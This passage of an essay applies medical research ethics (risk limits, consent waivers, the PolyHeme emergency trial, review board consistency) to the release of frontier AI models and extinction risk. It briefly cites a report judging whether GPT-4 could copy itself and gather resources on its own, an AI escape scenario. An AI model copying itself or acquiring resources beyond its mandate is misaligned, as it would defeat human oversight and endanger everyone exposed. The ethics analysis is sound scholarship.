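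For example, a liver biopsy kills between 0 and 40 people per 100,000, while one of the riskier car trips kills about 0.2 per 100,000. Several of the biopsy's other serious complications are more likely than equally serious injuries from sport. A biopsy therefore poses more than minimal risk. An allergy skin test poses no more than minimal risk, because each of its possible harms is less likely than a comparable harm from driving or sport.

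Rid and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show which activities make fair comparisons. Even the same activity can give very different answers, depending on how much of it is counted. The chance of dying in an ordinary car ride is at most about one in 300,000, but an American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about one in 95, according to Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*. A reviewer who compared a study with a lifetime of driving could therefore approve a risk over 3,000 times higher than one who compared it with a single ride. The lifetime figure has some merit, since most people would join a risky study only once, but it counts risk spread over a lifetime, whereas a study's participants may take on their risk in an afternoon.

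Alex John London gives a reason for making such comparisons. He holds that a study must show equal regard for everyone's basic interests, such as being healthy enough to pursue a plan of life. Sick participants must get care that at least some experts consider as good as any available. The extra risks participants take for the sake of the research must be no greater than those society lets people take for others in similar activities, such as firefighting. If we let a firefighter risk her life for strangers, we do not treat a research volunteer as less important by letting him take a similar risk.

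The main objection to London's test is that society may be wrong to accept the risks of the activity used for comparison. Some legal working conditions are too dangerous, and a study with the same level of risk would be too. Research may also differ from the comparison activity in ways that matter. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues point out that a firefighter faces a clear emergency in which particular people need rescuing, whereas the benefits of research are less certain and come later.

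A chemical plant near a town is a better comparison for a model release than firefighting is. Firefighters choose their work, but the plant's neighbors did not choose to live with its risks, and an explosion could kill many of them together. But no chemical plant could kill everyone on earth. London's test requires a similar activity that society has already accepted, and there may not be one for the gravest AI risks.

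### Whether any risk is too high

None of these methods settles whether a large enough benefit could justify any risk at all. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) reports that research regulations around the world set no upper limit on risk for consenting adults, but that most review committees regard some risks as too high even for them. Item 5 of the Nuremberg Code does set a limit, banning experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone. International guidelines for health research from 2016 also treat some risks as unjustifiable, however valuable the study and however willing the participants, but they give no numerical limit.

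David Resnik has proposed that research participants should not face more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Miller and Joffe, in *Limits to research risks* (2009), instead compare research risks with risks that people already take for others, such as donating a kidney. According to figures that Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues collect, living organ donors have between a 0.03% and a 0.5% chance of dying. A committee that set its limit at the top of that range would permit about 17 times as much risk as one that set it at the bottom.

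A common reason given for limiting the risks volunteers can accept is that a shocking death could destroy public trust in research. Segal and Wendler find this unsatisfactory because it implies that researchers could run a deadly study if nobody found out. They imagine ten volunteers who each accept a 50% chance of death in a study with a one-in-10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough patients had the illness, the expected benefit could exceed the five expected deaths, but Segal and Wendler still think the study would be wrong. They argue that the limit comes from consent itself. People make mistakes about their own interests, so they are better off if their consent cannot make such a study permissible, just as it cannot make enslaving them permissible.

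The opposing view is that competent adults should decide for themselves. Robert Steel argues that even a very dangerous study can treat its participants properly if its aims and its way of choosing participants respond to their values. Others who reject a fixed limit add that such a limit would make little difference in practice, because a very dangerous study would need strong evidence of an enormous benefit, which researchers can rarely provide in advance.

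Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe a middle course proposed by Williams and colleagues, who set no maximum risk but require the ratio of benefit to harm to rise steeply with the risk. For a low-risk study, the expected benefit to the population need only equal the expected harm to participants. It must be 100 times as large for a medium-risk study, and 1,000*x*² times as large for a high-risk study with an *x*% risk, where *x* is at least 1. A study with a 10% risk of death would therefore need an expected benefit 100,000 times the expected harm. Williams and colleagues offer these numbers mainly to start a discussion.

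Their scale would greatly lower the acceptable risk in Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence, which holds that people could gain years of life on average at any risk below about 97%. If a reviewer accepted all of Bostrom's assumptions, counted benefits and harms in years of life, and applied the scale to the whole population, the highest acceptable risk would be about 1.5%. The scale is for volunteers, and people who have not agreed to a risk presumably deserve at least as much protection.

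### A small risk to everyone

In medicine, a committee can usually judge a study by the risk to each participant, without much concern for the total risk. In an invented example, 100 healthy volunteers in a drug study each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of dying, while a company wants to release a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on earth and is otherwise harmless. The risk to each person is ten times lower with the model, but the expected number of deaths is 8,000, compared with 0.001 in the drug study.

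| | Drug study (invented) | Model release (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 100 | 8 billion |
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 0.001 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anybody dies | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if anybody dies | Almost certainly one | 8 billion |

Each person's risk from the release is half that of the car trip that Rid and colleagues use for comparison, while a volunteer's risk in the drug study is five times that of the trip. The release would therefore count as minimal risk on a test based only on each person's chance of dying, and the drug study would not. The release would also pass London's test and fall within Resnik's limit and any limit based on organ donation. The last step of the net risks test would not rule it out either, because that step adds up one person's risks from different procedures,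 not the risks of different people.

A test based on the total could easily give the opposite answer, because the release has eight million times as many expected deaths as the drug study. That doesn't automatically rule out the release, since a vaccine that killed 8,000 people and saved two million would be worth giving. But the company would need to expect benefits on a similar scale, and a slightly better chatbot would not provide them.

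It is not obvious whether the risk-benefit requirement is meant to apply to each participant separately or to total risks and benefits. The American rule of 1974 was about allowing "the subject to accept these risks", which suggests one person considering her own chances. The Declaration of Helsinki also puts the individual's interests above the gain in knowledge, and only a test for each person can enforce that. If committees looked only at totals, they could approve the near-certain death of one volunteer to save a hundred patients.

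However, the current Common Rule weighs "risks to subjects" against the importance of the knowledge, which does not grow just because more people take part. Suppose one team can answer a question with 100 volunteers, while another can answer it only by exposing a million people to the same 1 in 100,000 risk of death. About ten people would die in the second study. That study is plainly less reasonable, so the risk to each person cannot be all that matters. The rule is probably best read as requiring a study to pass two tests. The risk to each person must be low enough that the study does not sacrifice anyone, and the knowledge must be worth the total harm. Committees have rarely had to separate the two tests because few studies are large enough for the difference to matter.

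The expected number of deaths also doesn't show how likely it is that anyone will die, or whether humanity would survive. If doctors gave everyone on earth a vaccine with an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing each person, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, as with the model release. But the vaccine would actually kill roughly 8,000 people, while the release would almost certainly kill nobody. Read as a rule about total deaths, item 5 of the Nuremberg Code would forbid the vaccine but allow the release, because nobody has reason to believe that the release will kill anyone. Yet many people would think the release was the worse gamble, because it could wipe out humanity and the vaccine would not.

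*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), written shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, applies the same calculation to that product. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he does not think the figure settles the question, because philosophers have long disputed whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If it always did, a sufficiently terrible outcome could rule out almost any action. People should still cross streets, for example, even though doing so has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war.

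The expected loss is even larger if it includes people who might live later. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could live on earth in the future. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the present population. Häggström has some sympathy for this argument but considers it an impractical detour, since the death of everyone now alive is reason enough to worry.

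### The Faust parameter

A person can also state an acceptable risk without calculating it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. He put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson argues that many other things could wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth that risk.

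The 2% risk that Aaronson would accept on everyone's behalf is twice what Resnik would let a volunteer accept for herself, but the two limits are not quite comparable, because Aaronson expects the people at risk to benefit. If AI removed a 3% risk of extinction from other causes while adding a 2% risk of its own, the total risk would fall. The case for accepting 2% therefore depends on how large the other dangers are and how much of them AI would remove, and both are about as hard to estimate as the risk from AI itself.

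Häggström uses an analogy instead of giving his own parameter. A taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a gap in an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. AI offers far more than five minutes, but it also endangers far more people, and unlike the driver, its developers do not ask those people first.

He also warns against treating 2% as a limit for each new model. If it is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Suppose each release carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is then

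1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18% after ten releases. It passes one half at the 35th, where 1 − 0.98³⁵ = 0.507. Several companies each bring out more than one model a year, so 35 releases would not take long. To keep the total over 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

In reality, the risks would not be independent. If all the companies used the same training method and it turned out to be sound, one safe release would make the next one less worrying, and the total would rise more slowly. But each model is usually more capable than the last, so later releases might be more dangerous. Either way, Aaronson's 2% is for AI development as a whole, so a company that uses up all of it on one product leaves none for the next. In the last step of the net risks test, a committee adds up the risks of every procedure in a study. A reviewer of AI releases could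 similarly add each model's risk to the risks of those already approved, including other companies' models.

### Weighing without known probabilities

All these calculations need a probability. Before the first dose of a new drug, researchers can estimate it from animal tests and experience with similar drugs. Häggström thinks that nobody has a reliable estimate for the release of a new AI model. He still judges the current risk that AI will wipe out humanity to be well into double-digit percentages, and accepts that others may dispute this. His figure is for AI development in general, so it is not directly comparable with the probability assumed for the invented release. But it is at least 100,000 times as high, and if experts' estimates for a real release differed by even a factor of 1,000, a reviewer could justify nearly any verdict by choosing which estimate to use.

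The safety record of earlier models does little to narrow the range of plausible risk estimates. If every release carried a 2% risk of harm, 35 releases would still have a 49% chance of causing none. Ruling out a one-in-a-million risk per release with 95% confidence would take about three million safe releases, even if all the models were equally dangerous.

People have gone ahead despite this kind of uncertainty before. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on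 its own, added that fully characterizing the risks would take further research, and released the model. One difference is that the physicists had reduced their question to a calculation that others could check.

Medicine offers some guidance when experts disagree. *Comparative effectiveness research* (Lie, Chan and colleagues, 2017) discusses a comparison of two ways to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Both can cause serious bleeding, but experts disagreed about how likely it was. Lie and colleagues argue that a committee facing such disagreement must find out the full range of expert opinion before it decides. A reviewer of an AI model could do the same and check whether releasing the model would be reasonable at both ends of the range. If it would be reasonable only at the optimistic end, the company should have to show why the pessimists are wrong.

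In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel goes further and drops the risk-benefit ratio altogether. He adapts the rules of medical research to technologies with which people have little practical experience. He argues that balancing risks against benefits requires fairly accurate knowledge of both, including their size, and that people usually lack this knowledge for a new technology. Sometimes they do not even know what the possible harms are. He therefore requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, and relies on other conditions, such as containing harm and expanding gradually, to limit the danger.

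Van de Poel also distrusts forecasts because they can draw attention to dramatic but improbable disasters, such as "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Regulators who worry about such disasters may neglect less dramatic problems that are already hurting people. Some critics of AI extinction scenarios would agree. But a dramatic scenario may also be likely, and the only way to find out is to estimate its probability.

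The requirement of some expected benefit is very weak on its own. Almost any model would meet it, including one with a 10% chance of killing everyone, so nearly all the protection has to come from the other conditions. Those conditions also involve weighing. Van de Poel requires people to contain risks "as far as reasonably possible", and nobody can decide what is reasonable without comparing the danger with the burden of reducing it. Bernabe and colleagues similarly argue that in ordinary research, a reviewer who calls a risk unnecessary has already weighed it, if only by intuition.

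A company that decides to release a model has also weighed the risks, even if it writes down no numbers. Suppose it expects the model to save 80,000 lives and do no other good. On a simple count of lives, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of killing all eight billion people is below one in 100,000. By going ahead, the company acts as if the chance were lower. Van de Poel could fairly reply that this figure comes from the company's decision and is not evidence about the world, so writing it down would only make a guess look scientific.

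The figure is still useful, because a reviewer can calculate it without knowing the real probability. She can then ask the company for evidence that the risk is below one in 100,000, which is easier to provide than an exact estimate. Häggström likewise puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. If a company cannot do that, the reviewer has no basis for finding that the model's benefits justify the risk, even though she still does not know how dangerous the model is.

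## Proceeding when the people exposed have not agreed

Even if an AI company could show that the benefits of a new model justify its risks, the standards of medical research would also require consent from the people exposed. If someone declines a blood-pressure trial because she dislikes needles, researchers can't give her the drug, although a review committee has found the risks reasonable. And if she did agree, that wouldn't make an unreasonable risk acceptable.

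American law lets researchers proceed without consent in a few situations, but in each of them the risks must still be reasonable in relation to the benefits. The conditions for these exceptions matter for frontier AI because a company that releases a model exposes people to risks without having asked them, and it could not ask each of them individually.

### The lawful exceptions

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets five conditions for the Common Rule's general waiver of consent, at 45 CFR 46.116(f). For example, a team might want to search 20,000 old hospital records, without asking the patients for consent, to see whether those on a certain drug later had strokes. The study must pose no more than minimal risk. It must also be impracticable without the waiver, which might be true if many of the patients have moved or died. If the team uses records that identify people, the study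 must be impracticable without the identifying details. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the team must tell them about the study afterwards where appropriate. Separately, if someone was asked to let her data be stored and reused and she refused, a board cannot waive her consent to either.

The FDA had no equivalent for the drug and device studies it regulates until December 2023, when it issued *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent*. This waiver also applies only to minimal-risk studies.

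A less familiar waiver covers research on public benefit and service programs. A state might test whether families manage better when it pays a benefit weekly instead of monthly. The board may waive consent if state or local officials run the project or must approve it, and if the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. This waiver has no minimal-risk condition. Approval by public officials partly takes the place of each family's agreement, though the board must still find the risks reasonable.

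The exception for emergency research permits much greater risks. The FDA called the exception "narrow" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996). A patient whom paramedics find unconscious and bleeding after a car crash illustrates the conditions in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*.

The patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be "unproven or unsatisfactory", and researchers must need the study to find out what works. Her condition must prevent her from consenting, the treatment must begin before anyone can feasibly get consent from her legal representative, and researchers must have had no reasonable way to identify her in advance. The study must offer her a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other earlier research. Its risks must be reasonable given her condition, the standard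 treatment and what is known about the new one. The study must also be impracticable without the waiver of consent.

The researchers must work out how long they have to treat the patient and commit to trying to reach her representative within that time. If they cannot reach the representative, they must try to ask a relative whether he objects. Before the study starts, they must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publicly disclose its risks and expected benefits. An independent committee must monitor the data, and the researchers must publish the results. They must also tell the patient or her family about the study as soon as they can, and let her leave it without penalty.

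When a trial randomizes whole hospitals or towns, people may be unable to avoid the policy being tested. *Restrictive vs Liberal Blood Transfusion for Acute Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a British trial that assigned hospitals to give blood either readily or sparingly, and patients received their hospital's policy without consenting to it. All nine members of a patient panel supported this because both policies were already in normal use, but they insisted that doctors stay free to depart from the policy for a particular patient. Randomizing groups doesn't automatically remove the need for consent. Of 31 such trials in *Reporting of key methodological and ethical aspects of cluster trials in hemodialysis*, 22 reported obtaining consent from patients and three reported a waiver of consent.

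### The PolyHeme trial

Ambulances in the early 2000s did not carry blood, which has a short shelf life. Paramedics gave bleeding patients salt water, which restores volume but carries no oxygen. Northfield Laboratories, a small company in Illinois, made a substitute called PolyHeme from the oxygen-carrying protein in human blood. PolyHeme was compatible with every blood type and could be stored for more than a year. The FDA approved a trial in March 2003 under the emergency exception.

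Paramedics randomly gave badly bleeding patients either PolyHeme or salt water. When the patients reached the hospital, the salt-water group could get real blood, but the PolyHeme group went on receiving PolyHeme, up to six units in the first 12 hours after the injury. Staff tried to get consent at the hospital, but a patient stayed in the trial unless someone formally withdrew her. The trial enrolled 714 people.

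Communities varied greatly in what they learned about the PolyHeme trial. CBS News' *Substitute Blood, Without Consent* describes a health fair in Berwyn, Illinois, where 57 residents heard a presentation and one objected. Anyone who wanted to stay out of the trial could wear a light-blue bracelet reading "I Decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study". The regulation doesn't require such an opt-out. Lepley, writing for the university that ran the trial around Richmond, Virginia, reports that about 50 people there opted out after a series of public meetings.

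San Diego did much worse. According to the San Diego Reader's *Bad blood?*, the university posted its notice on an obscure part of its website and held a public meeting months before the trial began. The city put PolyHeme on ambulances in three of its poorest communities because injuries there were the most severe. It also agreed to keep Northfield's information confidential. The university was to receive $10,840 for each patient who completed the trial and much less for some who left early. Nancy King, a bioethicist, thought this might create a conflict between fully informing families and getting paid.

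King also helped write the best-known criticism of the trial. In an open letter to review boards, Kipnis, King and Nelson (2006) accepted the ambulance phase, because salt water cannot correct severe blood loss and paramedics had nothing better. They objected to the hospital phase, because the hospitals had blood, which is the standard treatment despite its risks. They thought comparing blood with PolyHeme was worthwhile, but only with patients who consented.

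Northfield's spokeswoman replied that there was growing evidence that early transfusions harm injured patients' immune systems (Agres, *Controversial blood trial continues*). The company could also point to the FDA's guidance. *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* (Stonecipher, 2007) explains that in 1998 the FDA interpreted "unproven or unsatisfactory" to cover cases where experts do not know whether the standard treatment is better than the new one. But nearly every properly designed trial starts from that uncertainty, so on this reading the condition excludes almost none of them. Stonecipher concludes that the trial may have complied with the guidance but not with a reasonable reading of the regulation. A review board in Milwaukee refused the trial because blood is not an unsatisfactory treatment, while boards at some 30 other hospitals approved it.

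Kipnis and colleagues suspected that the 12 hours without blood were meant to imitate a battlefield, where a wounded soldier may wait a long time for evacuation. The patients in the trial typically reached a hospital in 26 minutes. If they were right, injured civilians faced an extra risk in the hospital, without their consent, mainly for the benefit of soldiers.

An independent committee reviewed the deaths and complications four times during the trial and recommended completing it, Medical Device Daily reported. Of the 349 patients who received PolyHeme, 46 died (13.2%), compared with 36 of the 365 in the other group (9.9%). Chance could explain the gap, since the counts are compatible with anything from about one fewer death per 100 patients with PolyHeme to eight more. Lepley's article still opens with the claim that PolyHeme "may improve survival" when blood is unavailable, and gives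 the deaths much further down.

The FDA refused to approve PolyHeme in April 2009. Northfield Laboratories' *Northfield Receives Complete Response Letter for PolyHeme(R) BLA* (2009) quotes the agency's finding that the trial had missed its main goal and that PolyHeme put patients at higher risk of significant adverse events. The agency concluded that without a clinical benefit, the balance of risk and benefit was "unfavorable".

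The result doesn't prove that the boards were wrong to approve the trial, since they had to judge it on what was known beforehand. But they could have seen the weakness in the hospital phase, and several boards did.

The trial also shows that an unused opt-out proves little. In a later trial of plasma for injured patients, researchers interviewed 93 patients and family members. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* reports that none of them had known they could opt out, and that 8.6% would have done so if they had known. In a city the size of Richmond, 8.6% would be well over ten thousand people. Still, 90.3% were glad to have been enrolled, which is good evidence that most people accept this kind of research when their own life is at stake. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* reports that by 2019 the FDA had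 allowed more than 40 trials under the exception, with over 45,000 patients.

### A model release under the same conditions

The table applies both sets of conditions to the release of a frontier model that might seriously harm people who never use it. It treats everyone exposed as a research subject, although the law does not.

| Rule | Condition | Does a release meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
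| General waiver | No more than minimal risk | Not shown | A 2% chance of killing everyone would fail; a one-in-a-million chance might pass, but nobody has a reliable estimate |
| Both | Impracticable without the waiver | Partly | Nobody can ask eight billion people, but a company can learn a good deal from small trials with people who agree |
| General waiver | Identifiable data only where needed | Can pass | The company controls what data it uses |
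| General waiver | No harm to rights and welfare | Fails | People lose the chance to refuse a serious risk |
| General waiver | Information afterwards, where appropriate | Can pass | A public notice might do, except after a catastrophe |
| Emergency | Life-threatening situation | Fails | Most of the people exposed are not in immediate danger |
| Emergency | Existing treatments unproven or unsatisfactory | Fails for most uses | People already have adequate ways to write letters and code |
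| Emergency | Study needed to learn what works | Partly | Some effects appear only in use, but tests can reveal others |
| Emergency | Medical condition prevents consent | Fails | Most adults can answer; there are just too many of them |
| Emergency | No time to ask a representative | Fails | The company chooses the release date |
| Emergency | No way to identify subjects in advance | Passes for some harms | Nobody knows whom a swindler will cheat |
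| Emergency | Prospect of direct benefit | Fails for many non-users | They bear the risk and may get nothing |
| Emergency | Reasonable risks | Not shown | The answer depends on a disputed probability |
| Emergency | Attempts to get consent during the treatment window | Fails | There is no such window, and nobody contacts each person |
| Emergency | Community consultation and public disclosure | Can pass | The company would have to consult far beyond its customers |
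| Emergency | Independent monitoring | Can pass | The company could set up a committee and give it the data |
| Emergency | Freedom to leave | Fails | A non-user has nothing to leave |

The conditions that a company could meet fairly easily are mostly procedural, such as announcing a release in advance, describing the risks, holding public meetings and letting outsiders monitor the results. Under the emergency rule, these are additional protections for people whom researchers cannot ask for consent, and they don't make up for failing the earlier conditions.

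The best argument a company could make that the situation is an emergency after all is Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a patient with heart disease who will die without an operation. But the emergency exception would not let a surgeon try an experimental operation on that patient, however ill she was, because she is awake and he could ask her. A company that says it has no time to ask because a rival is about to release a similar model is also citing time pressure that the companies themselves created.

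### Vetoes, bystanders and the right to leave

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, much as Steel does for clinical trials, that asking everyone and stopping if anyone refuses would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. He also rejects asking everyone and following the majority. In a passage Häggström quotes, Hansson argues that anything short of a veto should not be called informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

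Medicine mostly avoids this problem because a patient can refuse a drug without stopping her neighbor from taking it. Van de Poel points out that some technologies also allow individual choice. Nanoparticles in sunscreen mostly put the wearer at risk, so a warning on the bottle lets her decide whether to use it. A nuclear meltdown would endanger everyone nearby, and a resident can't refuse that risk while the plant keeps running. A frontier model poses both kinds of risk. A user can avoid bad medical advice by not asking the model for it, but she can't opt out of an epidemic that someone else starts with a model's help.

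Even if a veto were desirable, a company would often not know whom to ask. Mollen calls this the identification problem and illustrates it with the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. She was crossing a road near Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit her. Neither Uber nor the state had made the public aware of the tests. Uber could not have asked for her consent beforehand, because nobody could have known she would be the one crossing.

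Earlier writers discussed the difficulty of identifying the people exposed mainly as an obstacle to consent. Mollen shows that it also undermines most of the other protections that research subjects have. Researchers cannot give extra care to vulnerable people, tell participants afterwards what happened or compensate the injured without knowing who these people are. France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara in the 1960s but did not acknowledge responsibility for the consequences until 2010. By then, many of the victims had died or were hard to trace. Meanwhile, nomads had collected contaminated scrap metal from the test sites and melted it down into jewelry and kitchen utensils, which harmed people who had never been near a test.

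For AI, the identification problem is most serious for moderate harms. A company cannot name in advance the pensioner whom a swindler will cheat using its model. A risk of human extinction exposes everyone, so the company knows whose consent it lacks, but any one of eight billion people could veto the work by refusing.

The right to withdraw fails for similar reasons. A volunteer in the blood-pressure trial can stop taking the pills at any time, which ends most of her risk, but someone who cancels her chatbot subscription is still exposed to what other people do with the model and to what the model does by itself.

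### Whether using AI counts as agreeing to it

Some people argue that the public has already consented to the risks of AI because so many people use it. This argument is somewhat persuasive for ordinary risks to users. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe knows that the dish may turn out badly and can use a cookbook instead, so a signed consent form is unnecessary.

The claim that chatbot users have agreed to the risks is weak if it means they gave informed consent. The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on human-subjects research, requires researchers to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks, begin with the information most likely to help a person decide, and let her refuse without losing anything she is otherwise entitled to. They may not ask her to give up her legal rights. Few people read a chatbot's terms of service, which typically limit the company's liability, and an employee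 whose boss requires her to use the model may not have much choice.

The more basic reply is that non-users are exposed too. Herzberg was a pedestrian when the car killed her. Even if seven billion people used AI and fully understood its risks, they could not accept those risks for the other billion who did not use it.

Using AI also does not show that the users themselves accept its gravest risks. A person who refuses to join a drug trial avoids the drug's dangers, so joining is some evidence of what risks she will accept. But a person who refuses to use AI gives up its benefits and remains just as exposed to a catastrophe, so she has good reason to use it even if she would vote to stop its development.

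### Agreement by a group

If individuals cannot each decide, perhaps a group could decide for them. Martin and Schinzinger, the engineering ethicists who described technology as a social experiment, proposed two conditions for cases where nobody can readily identify the people affected. The information a rational person would need must be widely available in understandable form, and consent must come from a group that represents many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk. For a chemical plant, the group might be people who live within a mile of it.

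Van de Poel objects that the proposal does not specify whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member has a veto again. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent, though he thinks it may be justifiable as another way of respecting people's autonomy. He also doubts that the first condition can be met when a technology's risks are still unknown.

Choosing the group would be difficult in the case of AI. A panel of a company's customers would leave out the people who bear the risks but get none of the benefits. People with the same exposure may also have opposite interests. On Bostrom's figures, an 85-year-old with cancer has reason to want superintelligence soon, while a healthy child has reason to wait. A panel could include both, but they would not be people "of like interests".

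Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit projects on this scale, but he thinks AI companies still need collective consent, meaning approval from the population through a democratically legitimate process. In his view, they would need it even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because success would disrupt the labor market and transform every part of society. He has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he wrote that none of this existed.

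Democratic approval is appealing because societies already use it to decide on speed limits and power stations, but a majority may approve a risk that falls mainly on other people. Residents across San Diego could have gained from a good blood substitute, but the city tested it in the districts with the most shootings and car crashes. Voters could similarly approve an AI model that saves most of them an hour a day but makes it easier to attack the clinics that a small number of dialysis patients depend on.

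One safeguard would be to require that each person's benefits outweigh that person's own risks, a principle that Hansson distinguishes from adding up everyone's risks and benefits. It would prevent the dialysis patients from being put at risk for the other voters' convenience. But as Mollen notes, applying it requires knowing who is exposed, so the identification problem returns. The principle might be workable if applied to groups, such as patients in general, the old, or people in poor countries, each of which would have to benefit enough from the model to justify its share of the risk.

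A risk of extinction doesn't single out a minority in this way, because extinction would also kill the people who voted to accept the risk. They would still be imposing it on those who voted against. Children could not vote, although they may have the most years to lose, and an election in one country cannot give consent for the rest of the world. Losing a vote is also easier to accept when a later vote can reverse the result. A town that regrets approving a factory can elect a new council and close it, but no later vote could reverse extinction.

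### Public buy-in

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably.

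The statement's two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, roughly match the two tests in research ethics. Scientists would judge the danger and the public would decide whether to accept it, and neither judgment could replace the other. The statement is stricter than the research rules because it asks for consensus on safety, while the rules ask only that risks be reasonable in relation to the benefits. It is also looser, because it doesn't define "strong" or explain how to measure buy-in. It applies only to superintelligence, so a company could accept it and still release its next chatbot without asking anyone.

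The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A campaigning organization commissioned the poll, and it covered only one country, so it can't establish what humanity wants. But the gap is so wide that different wording would probably not have produced strong support for going ahead.

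Even if the figures had been reversed, they would not have amounted to consent. Emergency researchers run similar surveys before their trials. In *Community Consultation and Public Disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, 92% of the 789 people surveyed "agreed with or were indifferent to" a study without prior consent. This was not consent, because some of the 92% were only indifferent and most of the patients who later entered the trial had not been surveyed. The survey helped a board decide whether the community would tolerate the study, which also had to meet all the other conditions. Polls on AI could similarly help a government decide whether to allow a release, provided that pollsters told people how large the risk might be and who would bear it.

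## Choosing who reviews, and how reliably reviewers judge

Even if polls showed the public would tolerate a new model, someone would still have to study the evidence and decide. In research on people, a review committee does this. Several bodies now do parts of this job for frontier AI, but they differ in what evidence they see and whether they can refuse approval. Review committees disagree with one another a good deal, which matters to anyone who wants to copy them.

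### What makes a committee independent

An American review board must include a nonscientist and someone with no tie to the institution, but doctors chair most of the boards that review medical research on children. Shah, Whittle and colleagues surveyed 188 chairs of such boards for *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), and 63% were physicians. About half of the chairs led boards at general academic medical centers, and 11% led independent boards.

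Most boards therefore review the work of colleagues, at an institution that may want the study to go ahead. In the PolyHeme trial, for example, the university in San Diego stood to earn money for each patient who completed the trial. Boards have some protection from this pressure, because members with a conflicting interest cannot review the study and a dean cannot overturn a refusal.

The board works from a written application that details the study's design, including the procedures participants will follow and the materials they will see (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021). But the board mostly has to take the application on trust. In *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (2011), Schrag describes an anthropologist who wanted to study minors' sexual identities without asking their parents. She exaggerated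 the danger of requiring the parents' permission, and the board agreed not to require it.

A board can approve, refuse, change or delay a study. *The Ethics Police?*, a paper on how boards see their own power, reports that delays are a common complaint among researchers. Boards rarely refuse a study outright. The power to refuse probably matters most because it gives researchers a reason to accept the changes a board wants.

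### How consistently committees judge

In 2002, Shah and colleagues telephoned review board chairs and asked them to rate the risk of several procedures when performed on healthy 11-year-olds for research. Under the American rules, a board may not approve research that poses more than a minor increase over minimal risk to children unless the research might benefit them directly. A chair who gave a procedure the highest rating therefore judged it too dangerous to perform purely for research.

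| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal risk | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| One antibiotic dose with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

The rows add up to less than 100% because some chairs did not know. The antibiotic is the most revealing case because the chairs were told the exact probability of death and that there were no other side effects. Shah and colleagues think the majority overestimated the risk, since by their figures a child is about as likely to die on a car trip across town at rush hour as from the antibiotic. Rid and colleagues later estimated the risk of one of the riskier car trips at a fifth of that, which makes the majority look more reasonable.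 Whichever estimate is right, the chairs still disagreed widely, and most of them had at least six years' experience on a board.

They also disagreed about what counts as a direct benefit. Sixty percent would count psychological counseling even if it had nothing to do with the research, and 10% would count payment, contrary to federal guidance. A direct benefit lifts the limit on risk, so with a lenient chair, a researcher could make a dangerous study approvable by adding a few free counseling sessions.

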